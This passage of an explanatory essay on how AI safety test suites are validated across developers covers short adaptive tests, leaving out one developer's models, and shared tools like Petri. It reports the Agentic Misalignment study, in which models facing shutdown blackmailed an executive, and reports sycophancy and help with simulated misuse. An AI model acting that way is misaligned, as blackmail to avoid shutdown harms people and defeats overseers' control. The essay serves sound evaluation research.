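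Enforcing the limit takes far more questions. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 at random from a large suite and passes a model if it fails no more than eight. A model with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time, one with a rate of 5% less than 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 6% less than 1% of the time. An adaptive test might need fewer questions, but only if the evaluator relies on difficulties estimated from other developers' models.

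Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured whether short tests recover the scores themselves. They built a 25-question test for each of their three safety factors and tried the tests on models they had left out of calibration, the step in which they estimated question difficulties and chose the questions.

| 25-question test | Typical error in the score | Same for 25 random questions | Rank correlation | Same for 25 random questions |
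|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 points | 6.2 points | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 points | 4.8 points | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 points | 6.7 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The 75 questions make up less than 2% of the full suite, so these are good results for tracking a model during development. The errors are still about as large as a 5% limit. Choosing the questions carefully also helped much less with contextual harm than with the other two factors.

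The held-out models were also related to models in the calibration set. For each of 20 trials, the researchers randomly assigned three quarters of the models to calibration and the rest to testing. Their list includes 36 models from Alibaba and has GPT-4o mini twice, under a general name and a dated one. When one of those two entries was in the test set, the other had about a 75% chance of being in the calibration set. The trials therefore show that the short tests work for new models from families already in the calibration set, but not that they would work for a new developer's models. Krumdick et al. and Spagliardi et al. also split their models at random.

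### Leaving out a whole developer

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a diagnostic program on patients from hospitals that also supplied its training data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) includes a constructed example in which a program was 93% accurate when the training and test sets both contained patients from every centre. When the program was instead trained on all centres but one and tested on the one left out, its accuracy averaged 76.7% and ranged from 61% to 89% depending on the centre.

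The equivalent for AI models is to treat each developer as a centre:

1. **Set aside every model from one developer, along with models derived from them.** In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, leaving out Meta would mean removing its 11 models as well as versions of Llama released by Nous Research, NVIDIA and DeepSeek.
2. **Do all the fitting on the remaining models.** This includes choosing the questions, estimating their difficulties and deciding on the number of factors. Zhu took this precaution when predicting benchmark scores, and fitted the factors again for each group of held-out models. Skipping it can create success out of nothing. In another of the constructed medical examples, choosing variables on the full data set gave 93.3% accuracy on labels that were completely random, and choosing them properly gave 51.7%.
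3. **Give the left-out models a short test and predict their results on every other question.** The prediction for each question should be a probability, which the evaluator records before running the full suite.
4. **Compare the predictions with the results in three ways.** The evaluator checks whether the models come in the right order, whether their overall failure rates are right, and which questions went wrong.
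5. **Repeat for every developer and report the worst case as well as the average.** An average could hide one company for which the suite fails badly. A comparison with randomly held-out models would show how much of the error comes from the change of developer.

The question-by-question comparison shows an evaluator whether a developer's models need an extra test. Suppose the fit predicts that a model will fail 10 of 500 requests, but it fails 30. If the 20 extra failures are spread evenly over the suite, the model is less safe than expected overall. If they all fall among 50 requests framed as fiction, this developer's models need an extra test of fictional framing.

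Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) came closest to this test for capabilities in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. They predicted openly available models' total scores from a tenth of each benchmark's questions, using the full results of 30 other models. They left out one model family in each of five runs: Qwen, Google, IBM Granite, Meta Llama and 01.AI. Separately, they fitted their methods to the weaker half of the models and tested them on the strongest 30%.

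| Models being predicted | Bowyer and colleagues' best method | An IRT-based method | Plain average of random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those used for fitting | 1.5 points | 1.8 points | 2.8 points |
| From a family left out of the fit | 1.5 points | 2.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Stronger than those used for fitting | 10.5 points | 3.7 points | 3.1 points |

Leaving out a model family lowered the best method's rank correlation only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.91. Testing on stronger models lowered it much more, from 0.95 to 0.65. A suite fitted to old models may therefore transfer better to a new company's models of similar ability than to an existing company's next, stronger model.

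The plain average of a model's scores on a random sample of questions is an unbiased estimate of its score on the full benchmark, whoever built the model, because it doesn't use other models' results. When new models resemble the old ones, its error is larger than that of methods that do use those results.

Ling and colleagues also kept the families used for fitting separate from those used for testing, and their results favour random questions more strongly. Random selection had an average error of 1.97 points on new families, while established methods that learn from past results had errors of 2.16 points or more. The most likely reason for the disagreement with Bowyer and colleagues is the amount of data, since Ling and colleagues fitted to only five models in their main experiments. Their own method did best, with an error of 1.70 points. It draws 128 random sets of questions and keeps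 the set on which a few other models' average scores are closest to their averages on a larger pool of questions. It uses past results only to reject sets that are unusually easy or hard. Its error was almost the same, at 1.73 points, when they fitted to older models and tested on newer ones.

Safety failures may transfer less well. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tried to predict which of an AI agent's points of attack would be weakest. Results from the same model on other kinds of task helped. But when the researchers left out all of a provider's models, predictions based on other providers' models did worse than a simple baseline. A few direct tests of the new model worked better.

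None of these studies predicts a left-out developer's answers to individual safety questions and checks the result against a pass mark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released the data needed to try this, but the test would be weak for some developers. For example, the data include six Claude models, only three of which completed all eight benchmarks. *ModelLens* (2026), which recommends models for particular tasks, holds out a much larger group of 4,943 models from families excluded from training. But it is designed to rank new models, so it would not show how well predictions work against a pass mark.

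### Suites that evaluators have run across developers

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their in-house safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies' models shared some weaknesses. For example, every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

Other results differed by developer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. A suite that counted false statements would favour the Claude models, while one that counted correct answers could favour OpenAI's. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to agree on a scoring rule for a shared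 pass mark to be meaningful.

Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in the same fictional scenarios. In one, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. One company's test exposed a failure in models from at least five companies, which is a good argument for sharing such tests.

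The same study also shows that even the questions may not work for every developer's models. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers had to adapt it for them. o3 then blackmailed in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but these rates are not strictly comparable with the other models' rates because the test was different.

With Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, developers can share a testing procedure instead of fixed questions. One AI model reads a short instruction, such as to find out whether the model being tested will deceive a user, then talks with that model and simulates any tools it needs. Another AI model scores the transcript. In Anthropic's first trial, with 111 instructions and 14 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did about equally well overall.

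A tool like Petri adapts the conversation to the target model, so it can find weaknesses that a fixed list of prompts would miss. But two models never face quite the same test, so a difference in their scores is harder to interpret. The AI judge may also be more lenient towards failures that resemble its own, as Goel and colleagues found when AI models graded factual answers.

Government researchers have also begun to work on suites for many developers. McFadyen and colleagues ran the capability tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, and two of the institute's researchers worked with Fonseca Rivera to run the eight safety benchmarks on models from 36 developers. Even a suite that works on every developer's models needs more than one score, because refusing harmful requests conflicts with answering harmless ones. The team used 25 adaptively chosen questions to predict how models ranked on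 a plain average of all eight benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 0.96 for a score that combined three refusal benchmarks in a consistent direction.

### What each result would justify

The right mix of shared and separate tests depends on what happens when evaluators leave out each developer in turn.

| Result for the left-out developer | What it would justify |
|---|---|
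| The ranking and the failure rates are both right | A shared core of tests with a shared pass mark, and a short version for frequent checks |
| The ranking is right, but the failure rates are wrong across the whole suite | A shared core for comparing models, with each model's failure rate measured directly before anyone applies the pass mark |
| The failure rates are wrong only for certain kinds of question | A shared core plus extra tests of those kinds for that developer |
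| The ranking and the failure rates are both wrong | Separate tests, and no comparison with other developers until evaluators know why |
| The predictions work for older models but not for stronger new ones | A shared core whose difficulties evaluators estimate again with each generation |

Results on held-out model families suggest that developers can share a core set of capability tests, as long as evaluators keep it up to date. For safety tests, the evidence so far supports sharing the questions and measuring each model's failure rate directly.

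A good result in the first row would still not cover failures that nobody has thought to test for. Evaluators need to do some open-ended testing of each developer's models to find those. When they find a new failure in one developer's model, they can add questions that test for it to the shared core and run them on the other developers' models.
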